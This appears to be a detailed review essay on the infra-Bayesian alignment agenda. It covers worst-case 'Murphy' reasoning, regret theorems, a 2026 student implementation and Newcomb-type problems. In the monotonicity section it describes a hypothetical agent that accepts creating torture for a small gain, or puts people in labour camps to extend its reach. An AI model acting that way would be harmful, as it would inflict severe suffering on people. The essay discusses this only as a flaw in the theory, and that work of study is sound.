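An infra-Bayesian agent instead prepares for the worst sequence that a hypothesis, or law, allows, as though a malevolent opponent called Murphy had chosen it. Suppose that the agent also loses 3 points whenever it sees a 1, and that one of its laws requires every second digit, starting with the first, to be 0. An agent that always makes the free move then loses at most 1.5 points per turn on average. The silly policy can lose 2.5, because Murphy can produce the alternating sequence. Its regret under this law is 1 point per turn, so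 any guarantee of low regret rules it out.

This also works for sequences that no law describes exactly. Matolcsi used one with a 1 at every square-free position (one whose number isn't divisible by any perfect square above 1, such as 4 or 9) and a 0 everywhere else. Suppose the agent has only a rough law, which requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9. That leaves two-thirds of the positions open, so an agent that always makes the free move loses at most 2 points per turn. About 61% of positions are square-free, so always making the costly move on this sequence would lose 0.61 × 3 + 1, or about 2.8 points per turn. The rough law is therefore enough to rule out that policy too. A classical agent whose hypotheses were all simple machines with random outputs would have no such guarantee, because each hypothesis would make the full sequence vanishingly unlikely.

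The protection fails when things go unexpectedly well. Matolcsi described an agent that had learned that a hot stove always burned its hand. It was raining and the agent had just stubbed its toe, the kind of bad luck it expected in a world run by Murphy. Then the rain stopped and the agent found a coin in its pocket. If this luck was worth more than avoiding a burn, and no law explained it, the agent was not guaranteed to behave sensibly afterwards and might touch the stove. Murphy would never allow that much good luck just to cause one burn, so acting stupidly after it would not make a policy's worst case any worse.

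Kosoy answered that an agent might touch the stove because it was still exploring, and that the first people to play with chemicals may have looked just as foolish. She also thought that a natural algorithm wouldn't touch it unless some plausible hypothesis implied a benefit. Matolcsi replied that his agent had already burned itself many times, and that it was strange for the weather to cancel what it had learned. Kosoy then proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent's policy should approach one that remains best when a little noise enters the world. She soon withdrew it after realising that two hypotheses, one more detailed than the other, can both be true even if no single policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may have to touch the stove occasionally.

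In this case, at least, theorists got quick feedback without an experiment, because a counterexample ruled out a bad definition within one discussion. But the counterexample couldn't show whether a real AI would ever behave like the agent with the stove.

Another fix Matolcsi considered was to add laws that cap the agent's average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. But such a law must specify the period for the average. If the period is a fixed number of turns, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually break the law. If it is the agent's whole life, the agent may be unable to test such laws in time. For example, under one law the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold. To test this law, the agent would have to let the stove burn it for half its life.

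Classical theory can also handle more than the usual motivation for infra-Bayesianism suggests. Suppose every second bit of a string is zero, as in Kosoy's example, and the other bits follow no computable pattern. Matolcsi cited a 2011 paper in which Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, learns to predict the zeros. When he wrote, it was still an open question what happens if those bits are only usually zero. The theorem covers only prediction, so it doesn't show that an agent that also had to choose actions would do well. Matolcsi concluded that the infra-Bayesian guarantees were "pretty weak" but still some improvement, and that infra-Bayesianism plausibly brought the problem closer to a solution.

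### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi had the most mixed feelings about infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel presented in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* as a way for an agent to reason about a universe that contains it. AIXI looks for a short program that produces its observations. But even if a few equations describe the whole universe, the program must also specify where in the universe the agent is, which makes it very long. A physicalist agent describes the universe from outside, then uses a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to work out which computations the universe is running, including the agent's own.

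The agent's values also concern computations. This helps with an old puzzle about an AI that cares about humans, then reads a chemistry textbook that describes only atoms. If the AI cares about the computations that make up a human life, it can still care about them after reading the textbook. Matolcsi thought it was a good sign that a theory built for one problem offered a solution to another, though he was uncomfortable with the assumption that everything valuable is a computation.

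The mathematics, however, did not allow an agent to give any computation a value below zero. Kosoy and Appel called this the monotonicity principle. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), Matolcsi explained it with a choice. If the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years, a child gets an ice cream. Say that the torture is worth −100 and the ice cream +1, and that running an exact copy of the same torture adds nothing to its badness. The outcomes are then as follows:

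| | The same torture is already happening elsewhere | It is not happening elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses | −100 | 0 |
| Agent accepts | −99 | −99 |

An agent that can't rule out the first column judges each choice by its worst outcome, which is −100 for refusing and −99 for accepting, so it accepts. The torture might already be going on in some unobserved place, such as inside quarks, and in that case one more copy makes no difference. The ice cream still adds value, because in the worst case nobody is already having it. The argument also works if extra copies do matter, as long as there could be an enormous number of them and the badness grows more slowly than their number. Matolcsi thought many people would agree that badness grows this slowly.

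Kosoy never denied that this was a serious problem. About a year after publishing the framework, she wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. One proposed solution was that the agent might not cause much suffering in practice, since in a finite universe any region used for suffering can't be used for happiness. Matolcsi found this far too weak. He argued that the agent might still put everyone on Earth in labour camps if that let its probes reach a slightly larger part of the universe. It might also create torture chambers because it had not yet simulated the joy of rescuing someone from one. He would rather have an AI that killed everybody to make paperclips. He considered the framework basically a failure, so he didn't look closely at Physicalist Superimitation, the alignment protocol Kosoy had built on it.

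Kosoy, evidently replying to his post on monotonicity, pointed out that infra-Bayesianism leads to the principle only if one assumes that anything at all might be running somewhere. She and Appel had assumed this because it made hypotheses behave well when the agent refined its picture of the world. She suspected this would matter for learning but didn't know whether it was necessary. She also stressed that she was not proposing to build an all-powerful AI on the first philosophical assumptions that occurred to her.

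Matolcsi and Kosoy disagreed more generally about what such an AI should do. Matolcsi expected the universe to contain surprises, and wanted an AI that would report a strange discovery and let people decide how to respond. Kosoy was more hopeful that enough mathematics would resolve these questions before anyone had to trust the answers.

### A repair in 2025

Kosoy later found a way to remove the principle. Her husband, Marcus Ogren, presented her mathematics in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). Under this approach, a computation counts as running if the history of the physical universe is compatible with only one answer to it. For example, once a working calculator has multiplied 7 by 9, the history is compatible only with the answer 63. If nothing had ever depended on the product, the history would be compatible with any answer.

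The original bridge transform always included the possibility that every computation was running. The new version, the conservative bridge transform, starts from possibilities in which as little as possible is running. Kosoy describes this as assuming that a program does not run unless the agent's beliefs contain a reason why it must. If the agent has no reason to think the torture is already happening, the first column of the table disappears. Refusing is then worth 0 and accepting is worth −99, so the agent refuses.

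Kosoy used a new definition and some proofs to meet the objection that had led Matolcsi to call the framework a failure. He had seen no way to do this without changing the whole machinery. With the old transform, however, making a belief more specific never added new possibilities to the result, and with the new one it can. Ogren notes in a footnote that an agent can start with complete ignorance about computations and physics and end up with a confident claim that the two are entirely unconnected. This may matter because Kosoy had made the original assumption for the sake of how refinement works, though she may have meant a different kind of refinement.

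Kosoy also thinks the old principle contained some truth about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but can't confidently learn that it isn't running anywhere. Whether the agent turns down the ice cream may therefore depend partly on the beliefs it started with about whether the torture is happening somewhere else.

Ogren says the biggest remaining gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism is that it isn't connected to learning theory. Nobody had yet found a definition of regret under which physicalist agents could learn, let alone proved a bound on it. Theorists did prove new regret bounds for ordinary infra-Bayesian agents in 2024 and 2025.

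## The regret theorems of 2024 and 2025

The new bounds began with Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a learner that chooses one of several options, or arms, in each round and then sees an outcome, which determines its reward. In the classical version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. Kosoy replaces this distribution with a credal set, a set of distributions over outcomes, which is also fixed but unknown. Nature may draw the outcome from any distribution in the set, and may change its choice from round to round in response to what the learner does.

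One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their total number of trips is steady on average, but nobody can predict how many will go to each place, and the lights may affect the choice. If beach drivers wait 10 seconds on average at a red light and cinema drivers wait 30, the worst case is that everyone goes to the cinema. A green light for either road holds up a street that crosses both, so the city gains nothing in the worst case by keeping the beach drivers' wait shorter. To find the setting with the best guarantee, the city has to learn how many trips people make in total, but not how they choose between the two destinations.

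Older theories don't cover this case. The classical theory assumes a fixed distribution of trips. The theory of adversarial bandits allows rewards to change arbitrarily over time, but when there are infinitely many arms it requires the reward to vary smoothly from one arm to the next. The reward may not vary smoothly here, because drivers might all switch roads when a red light lasts longer than some threshold.

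Kosoy pays for the extra generality with a weaker definition of regret:

regret over T rounds = T · maxₓ min_ζ E_ζ[r(x, y)] − min_ν E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)]

Here x is an arm, y an outcome and r(x, y) the reward. In the first term, ζ ranges over the distributions in the arm's true credal set, so the term is the most that a learner who knew the credal sets could guarantee. In the second, ν ranges over all the ways nature could behave without leaving those sets, so the term is what the actual learner earns in the worst case. If everyone happens to drive to the beach all year, the city could have done better with different lights, but the difference isn't regret under this definition.

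### An optimistic learner

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a list of the hypotheses it hasn't yet ruled out. It picks the one that guarantees the highest reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly, until the average outcome is precise enough to shorten the list substantially. It then discards the hypotheses that fit the average badly and picks again from the rest.

This optimism is safe because the favourite's guarantee is at least as high as the true one. If the outcomes fit the favourite, the learner earns about what it could have earned by knowing the truth. If they don't, it rules the favourite out. Kosoy proved that the list can shrink substantially only a limited number of times, so the learner can't be disappointed for long. Her main theorem is

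regret ≤ Õ(R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √T + D_Z² · C).

The Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, roughly how many numbers are needed to specify one. D_W is the number of independent conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. R is large when the same hypothesis constrains outcomes much more sharply under some arms than under others. S is the sine of the angle at which a credal set meets the edge of the space of possible outcomes. If the angle is shallow, a small error in the estimate can change the worst case a lot, so the bound grows as S approaches zero.

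The √T comes from ordinary statistics. The average of T noisy outcomes is typically off by about 1/√T, and the learner's loss per round shrinks at the same rate, so its total loss over T rounds grows like √T. The table compares √T with faster-growing bounds and omits all other factors.

| Bound on total regret | Loss per round after 100 rounds | Loss per round after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| √T | 0.10 | 0.01 |
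| T^(2/3) | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| T^(3/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| T/10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first and last bounds are equal after 100 rounds, but a learner can satisfy the last one while losing a tenth of a point in every round forever, so it may have learned nothing. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound of T is even less informative, because even a policy that always picks the worst arm satisfies it.

No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because Kosoy's bandits include classical bandits, and theorists had already proved that √T is the best possible rate for those. She got a better rate for problems with a gap, where any wrong hypothesis that would lead the learner to a worse arm also makes clearly wrong predictions about that arm. For these problems, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, which doubles between 100 and 10,000 rounds while √T rises tenfold.

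The rate can hide very large constants. Kosoy gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants for problems with finitely many outcomes. A very small problem might have three outcomes, two dimensions of hypotheses, one condition on the average outcome and rewards between 0 and 1. Even if R and S are both 1, their best possible value, the regret bound under her suggested settings exceeds the total reward available until the learner has played about 150 million rounds. IUCB may learn far sooner, because the bound limits only how badly it can do, and the easiest way to find out is to run it.

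Brendan O'Donoghue, Tor Lattimore and Ian Osband had already found in experiments on repeated games that an optimistic algorithm often did better than a standard adversarial-bandit method, even though the standard method had the better proved bound. Kosoy notes that they had no solid theoretical explanation for this. Her logarithmic bound applies to such games when there is a gap and suggests an explanation, but she proved the bound for her own algorithm, not theirs.

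Her proof also requires each hypothesis to fix some averages exactly and leave everything else open. The city example meets this condition because the expected total number of trips is an exact number, but a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 does not. With only two outcomes, a hypothesis of the permitted kind must either fix the chance of heads exactly or leave it completely open, so the theorem doesn't cover the standard illustration of a credal set.

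One of Kosoy's negative results shows why she had trouble with inequalities in her early attempts. She constructed a family of problems with a dimension D in which no algorithm can keep regret below the order of T^((D−3)/(D−1)). With D = 21, that is T^0.9, or about 0.4 points of regret per round after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Showing that this limit applies to every algorithm required a proof, because simulations can only test particular algorithms.

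### A market of hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, removed the restriction to exact averages. Each of their hypotheses, which they call models, assigns every action a closed convex set of distributions over what the agent might observe. An action can also be a complete policy for an episode of many steps, so the framework includes a form of reinforcement learning. Appel and Kosoy define regret as in the thesis, and the agent has to keep it low for every true model, of which there may be several. If "people make 100 trips in all" and "people make 100 trips, all to the beach" are both true and both among the models, the agent must do about as well as the more useful one allows.

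Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han had worked out how hard such problems are when every model is an ordinary probability distribution. Their measure, the decision-estimation coefficient, rests on the idea that a good action should either earn well or teach the learner something. It is the loss that the learner must risk, in the worst case, against models that its actions can barely tell apart from its current estimate. Appel and Kosoy adapted it to convex sets and proved that

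regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here dec(ε) is their version of the coefficient, and a smaller ε means the models are harder to tell apart. A separate procedure produces the estimates and may fail with probability δ. If it succeeds, β limits the total amount by which the estimates violate the true model over T rounds, and α limits the total amount by which they overstate the reward.

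Classical theory doesn't need α, because an estimate close to the true distribution also gets the reward about right. With convex sets, an estimate can fit the true model and still get the reward wrong. In Appel and Kosoy's example, the true model guarantees that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, and the arm always gives 0.8. The estimate is always 0.9, which is consistent with the model but too high every time.

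They designed a prediction market to keep both errors small. Each model has an imaginary bettor who bets against the market's odds whenever the odds violate the model. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept violating a true model, its bettor would eventually own more than all the money in the market, which is impossible. Another bettor always bets that the reward will be lower than the market expects, which limits optimism for the same reason. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had earlier used a similar market to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

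The market needs little data. With finitely many models, β is at most ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models and δ is the chance of failure. At a 1% chance of failure, this bound is about 12 for a thousand models and about 26 for a billion.

The lower bound on regret is looser than the classical one. For example, if dec(ε) shrinks like the square root of ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like √T. After 10,000 rounds, the unavoidable loss could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1 points per round, ignoring constants. Together, the two bounds still separate problems an agent can learn at some reasonable rate from those it can't, provided a good enough estimator exists.

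Appel and Kosoy applied their method to a version of the thesis problem with finitely many actions and outcomes, and reduced the factor of D_Z² in the bound to D_Z. With 20 dimensions and every other factor set to 1, the old bound guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of a point per round after 16 million rounds, while the new one guarantees it after 40,000.

They also studied worlds with a fixed list of states, in which each action leads to the next state according to a credal set. For each step and state, it is enough to learn one recommended action and a minimum value for taking it, rather than the full credal sets, while assuming nothing about the other actions. Every such world has a true description in this simplified form that loses none of the guaranteed reward. The resulting bound is Õ(H√(S³AT)), where H is now the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number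 of actions and T the number of episodes.

### Peer review and older questions

The second of these applications is the best evidence that the theory can be used to answer questions from outside the agenda. Yi Tian and colleagues had studied the same problem to find out how a player can learn a game against an opponent it doesn't control. Their bound grew like T^(2/3), and Appel and Kosoy reduced this to √T. The improved bound is a result that outsiders would want, and Matolcsi had complained in 2023 that infra-Bayesianism had few of those.

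The new bound improves on the older one less in practice than you would expect from the rates. With 10 states, 5 actions, episodes of 10 steps, and rewards scaled so that the agent can guarantee itself at most one point per episode, the new bound is about 707√T and the older one about 37T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. The new bound is larger than the total reward at stake for the first 500,000 episodes, and it doesn't become smaller than the older bound until about 50 million episodes.

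Appel and Kosoy's paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue for such mathematics. The thesis supervisor, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, co-wrote a widely used textbook on machine learning theory. So specialists with no stake in the agenda have found the work sound enough to accept, though conference reviewers may not check every step of an 83-page paper. The reviewers were also judging its value to learning theory. The paper's examples are household robots, self-driving cars and investment portfolios, and a reader could accept all of it and still think the alignment plan has no chance.

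A third paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), connects more directly with an older question. Kosoy dropped probabilities and rewards, and asked how often a learner must make mistakes when more than one answer can be right. For example, a machine might have many buttons, one of which always lights a green lamp, while each of the others may light a green or a red one. Each round, someone presses a button, and the learner must say beforehand which colours are possible. It makes a mistake if it leaves out the colour that appears or includes a colour the button can never produce.

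The learner can't tell from a green lamp whether red was possible. If it always answers "green or red" and someone keeps pressing the special button, it will be wrong every time and never find out. Suppose it instead answers "green or red" until it has seen a button light green 100 times and never red, and then switches to "green only". In 10,000 rounds, it can make 100 mistakes on the special button and about 100 more on other buttons, one for each button that lights green 100 times and then red. That is about 200 in total. Kosoy's theorem implies that no learner that answers without randomising can guarantee fewer than 100.

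In classical problems of this kind, the number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or can grow as fast as the number of rounds, T. Kosoy proved that ambiguous problems have exactly one more possibility, growth like √T, up to logarithmic factors. Learning theorists already knew these three rates from "apple tasting", a problem that David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long described in 2000. In apple tasting, the learner finds out the right answer only when it predicts a particular one of the two labels. Kosoy showed that every apple-tasting problem translates into an ambiguous one with the same best possible number of mistakes, which explains why the rates match. She credits the learning theorist Shay Moran with suggesting that she look at apple tasting.

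In most of these links, the agenda borrows from the wider field. Kosoy cites two papers as recent research on bandits and reinforcement learning with hypotheses of this kind: her own thesis and the paper with Appel. A year or two is a short time for other researchers to start using a theory paper, but if a learning theorist built on these bounds for reasons unrelated to alignment, that would be better evidence of their value than another paper from the same group.

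### Proved bounds and usable programs

Kosoy ignored computing time in her thesis, listing it as a problem for later work, and Appel and Kosoy also left it out. With a billion models, their market needs little data, since β is only 26, but it needs a lot of computing time. The algorithm has to track a billion bettors and find odds that balance all their bets. It must then search for the best mixture of actions against every model it hasn't ruled out. In the version with episodes, each of those actions is a complete policy.

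Nobody knew whether an algorithm could achieve a √T regret bound in polynomial time for the worlds with a list of states. Appel and Kosoy mention an efficient algorithm for a similar game, but it has to observe the opponent's moves, and there are none to observe when the opponent stands for everything the agent doesn't understand about the world.

Kosoy has written that she hopes eventually to have practical algorithms with infra-Bayesian regret bounds, proved or at least conjectured, for a rich enough class of hypotheses. She acknowledged that even for ordinary Bayesian agents, such algorithms were known only for limited classes, such as worlds with a small number of states. Theorists can rule out such algorithms for some very large classes, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time limit. Because of deep learning's success, she believes a useful class lies between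 these extremes, but she said she could only speculate about what it looks like.

The theorems of 2024 and 2025 give regret bounds for hypotheses that a few numbers can describe, for finite lists of models, and for small tables of states. None of these is close to the class Vanessa Kosoy has in mind, and the papers don't claim an efficient algorithm even for the tables. The theorems do show that an agent can learn from hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified, and in the best-understood cases can do so at the same √T rate as a classical learner. This was in doubt before 2024, and the agenda would have lost its main framework if it had proved false.

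### How far this is from an aligned AI

A robot with only 30 on-off sensors has about a billion possible readings, so a bound that grows with the number of states to the power of 3/2 is useless for it. Neural networks handle far more complicated inputs, but these proofs don't involve them, and Kosoy's theory doesn't yet explain how they do it.

The agent also needs at least one of its models to be true in every round. This is a much weaker requirement than a complete description of the world, but a model that is right 999 times in 1,000 doesn't meet it. Kosoy's example is an app that learns which emojis fit a conversation, but whose user occasionally picks one that makes no sense. She set such exceptions aside, and reports that early attempts to handle slightly wrong hypotheses suggest the classical methods don't work.

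Two further assumptions matter more for alignment. First, the agent's earlier actions never change the value that the best action guarantees in the next round, which rules out traps, or irreversible mistakes. Second, Appel and Kosoy give the agent its reward function at the outset, so it only has to learn how the world responds to its actions. An alignment protocol such as COSI would have to infer what its users value, and these theorems don't limit how long that would take or how wrong the answer could be.

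## The first working implementation, in 2026

In May 2026, a group of students published what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards. They worked outside CORAL, through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for three-month, part-time projects. Their mentor, Paul Rapoport, has a doctorate in mathematics and lists his own research project on infra-Bayesian physicalism, so this was not a test by sceptics. The students' main claim is that infra-Bayesian agents do better than classical ones in the worst case.

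The 2026 implementation builds on the mathematics that Appel and Kosoy published in 2020 in the series that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They have since added a note saying that they no longer recommend the series to beginners and that its notation is obsolete.

### How the agent stores a belief and updates it

A credal set can contain infinitely many distributions, but a program doesn't have to store them all. If a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst case for any bet on it is at one end of the interval, so the program only needs to store 0.4 and 0.6. The students' agent does the same for each credal set, storing only its corners and dropping any corner that could never be the worst case.

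As in the theory, the programmer can assign weights to the possibilities or leave them unweighted. If they are unweighted, the agent judges each policy by how it does under the worst possibility for that policy. The programmer can also nest a weighted combination inside an unweighted one, or the reverse.

In each round, the agent works out the worst expected reward for each candidate policy, including some that choose at random. It picks the policy for which this is highest and draws an action from it. Then it sees the result and updates.

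The update is the least obvious step. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1 whatever it does. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, and wins $1 if it correctly guesses red or black. Before the draw, the agent should plan to guess black, because that plan wins on black and yellow and so has a 2/3 chance of success whatever the proportions. A plan to guess red has only a 1/3 chance if none of the balls are yellow.

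If the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and applies Bayes' rule separately to every possible mixture, black might have no chance, while red has at least a 1/3 chance. A maximin agent therefore drops its plan and guesses red. To prevent this, Appel and Kosoy attached a constant to each distribution for the reward the agent would have earned in the cases it has now ruled out. They call the result an a-measure. The agent also doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities to add to 1. In the table, the first number in each sum is the chance of winning by guessing correctly, and the second is the constant.

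| Mixture | Guess red | Guess black |
|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
| No yellow balls | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 |
| Worst case | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent still guesses black, as it had planned. It then rescales all its a-measures together, which doesn't change the ranking.

### Two simple bandits

The students first tested their program on a problem with a known answer. If an infra-Bayesian agent's belief is a single a-measure, it has only one case to consider, so it should act exactly like a Bayesian agent. They gave both agents the same list of possible payout rates and ran them on four two-armed bandits with the same random seeds. The regret curves were identical. This is evidence that the code works, since a difference would have revealed a bug, but the test doesn't measure whether infra-Bayesianism is useful.

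In the next experiment, each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and an unknown process resets the chances of a 1 before every pull. The chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. Past results don't help predict the next pull. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest possible chances, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls the second arm. In the worst case, the first arm's chance is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4, so the agent averages 0.3 points less per pull than someone who knew the chances.

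The students compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. An agent that is certain the first arm is better always pulls it, and loses 0.5 points per pull on average if the first arm's chance of reward is really 0.3 and the second's is 0.8. Its worst-case regret over 100 pulls is therefore 50 points, compared with 30 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

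But a Bayesian has no reason to start out so certain. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over both ranges would expect 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, and would also pull the second. The students acknowledge this, but argue that the ranges alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use, and that some priors lead to the wrong arm.

Bayesians have worked on this problem too. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Buening et al., 2023) studied agents that adopt a worst-case prior, the one that makes the best achievable reward as low as possible, and found their policies more robust than those that assume a uniform prior. The students didn't include such an agent. Here, the worst-case prior puts all its weight on chances of 0.3 and 0.4, so an agent that used it would pull the second arm as well.

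The infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls, and the students list linear regret among their limitations. This doesn't contradict the √T theorems, because Kosoy's thesis defines regret relative to the best guarantee, which is 0.4 per pull here, and the agent has no regret by that standard. The students didn't program either of the algorithms from those theorems, so we can't tell from their results whether IUCB learns faster than its very loose bound suggests.

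### The trap bandit

The students' last experiment is the only one in which the agent learns something despite Knightian uncertainty. The agent chooses between two arms, one that gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and one that does so with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. The world may also be risky, in which case the arm with the higher probability is a trap that occasionally takes away 1,000 points. The Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents both start with even odds on which arm is better. The Bayesian agent also assigns a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns none and prepares for the worse case.

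| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.60 | 144.00 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.60 | 144.00 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.60 | 960.00 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.60 | 40.00 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.40 | 4.80 |

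A greedy agent always takes the action that looks best at the moment. The students also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were true. With the wrong prior, this did almost as badly as the greedy agent, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645 and a median regret of 595.20.

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each such pull then loses an average of 10 points to the trap but otherwise gains 0.4 points over the neighbouring arm, for a net loss of 9.6 points. So in a typical risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once and then avoided it. The Bayesian with the wrong prior seems to have kept pulling it until a catastrophe happened or the run ended.

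This is the students' best evidence for their claim. Their agent matched a Bayesian that had the right prior, without needing that prior. But the other Bayesian did so badly only because its prior was very wrong. With these numbers, a greedy Bayesian avoids the trapped arm as long as it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%, because 4% of 10 points equals the 0.4 points it would gain in a safe world. A Bayesian that had no idea and put the chance at 50% would have been about as careful as the infra-Bayesian agent.

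The infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it perform badly in safe worlds. It worked out which arm was better but then avoided it, pulling it once and the worse arm 99 times, for a median regret of 39.60 out of a possible 40.

The students caused this by putting the safe and risky worlds in the same set. If they had treated the worlds as rival hypotheses, the agent could have learned which was true, but the students would have had to choose a weight for each. A programmer who wants to avoid choosing a prior must therefore decide which possibilities the agent should never weigh against each other. That decision can matter as much as the prior, and it isn't obvious that people will make it better.

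After a catastrophe in this experiment, the agent loses points but can keep playing and avoid that arm from then on. Despite the experiment's name, these catastrophes therefore aren't traps in Kosoy's sense, and the experiment doesn't address irreversible mistakes.

### Newcomb's problem

The students' version of Newcomb's problem has a transparent box containing $1 and an opaque box. A predictor reads the agent's policy and puts $10 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that one. If the predictor is right with probability a, the expected winnings are:

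taking one box: 10a

taking both boxes: 10(1 − a) + 1

The two choices are worth the same when a is 0.55. With a 90% accurate predictor, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. With a predictor that guesses at random, they earn $5 and $6. The students tried a range of accuracies, and their agent consistently picked the better policy. It did the same in two other games with predictors, including a version of Death in Damascus, in which a traveller tries to avoid Death, who has predicted where the traveller will go. In some of these games the best policy is to choose at random.

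This is less impressive than it sounds. The program contains all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent has nothing to learn. An ordinary program that calculated the two amounts above and picked the larger would do equally well.

The students also claim that their agent takes one box for the right reason. An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its choice will cause, so it takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. An agent using evidential decision theory takes one box because doing so is evidence that the money is there. The students think evidential reasoning confuses correlation with cause and will go wrong in similar problems. Whether infra-Bayesianism helps with problems like Newcomb's was already disputed. Matolcsi, despite his criticism, thought it well equipped for them, while others doubted that it added anything.

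### The Nirvana trick

Thomas Larsen explains the original solution in *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, using $1 in the transparent box and $100 in the opaque one. The agent doesn't know what Omega, a perfect predictor, has predicted, so it considers both possibilities and judges each policy by its worse outcome. Taking only the opaque box would be worth $0 if Omega had expected the agent to take both, and taking both would be worth at least $1, so the agent would take both.

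To avoid this, Appel and Kosoy gave infinite reward, or "Nirvana", to any case in which the agent does something Omega didn't predict.

| | Omega predicts one box | Omega predicts both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $100 | infinite (instead of $0) |
| Agent takes both | infinite (instead of $101) | $1 |

The worst case is now $100 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so the agent takes one box. Murphy, the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case, never picks a world in which Omega is wrong.

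A commenter on Matolcsi's critical review called this a "philosophical shell game" and asked why the modeller doesn't just cross out the impossible cases, instead of giving them infinite value and then ignoring them. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, another reader thought the trick merely disguised an evidential agent that was certain Omega would be right. Someone, apparently Larsen, replied that the two do match in Newcomb's problem but differ in others.

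The critics are right about Newcomb's problem itself. The two infinite entries do all the work, and the modeller put them there.

The case for infra-Bayesianism is better when several problems are considered together, as in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. In one problem, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or if there are termites and the owner won't. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. But an owner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, while one who would refuse loses $10,000. Causal decision theory correctly recommends refusing, though it fails in Newcomb's problem.

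Both theories fail in counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid on heads. People who would pay gain $4,950 on average, yet an agent following either theory refuses once the coin has landed heads. An infra-Bayesian agent solves all three problems with the same construction.

The newer construction avoids infinite rewards by letting the probabilities in a hypothesis add up to less than 1 and treating the missing probability as the chance of a logical contradiction. If the agent departs from the predicted policy, the probabilities add up to 0. Murphy gains nothing by choosing such a world, because it has no outcomes in which the agent could lose anything. This is tidier, but the modeller still has to specify which combinations are contradictory.

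### Kosoy's answer about learning

Kosoy replied to the commenter on Matolcsi's review that the trick was a detail. In her view, causal and evidential decision theory are too simple to be the right comparison, because they assume the agent already knows how the world works. She wanted to compare agents that have to learn this by playing repeatedly. A classical reinforcement learner learns to take one box in the original Newcomb's problem, she wrote, but it can fail to reach the best reward in other games of this kind. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game meets a condition called pseudocausality.

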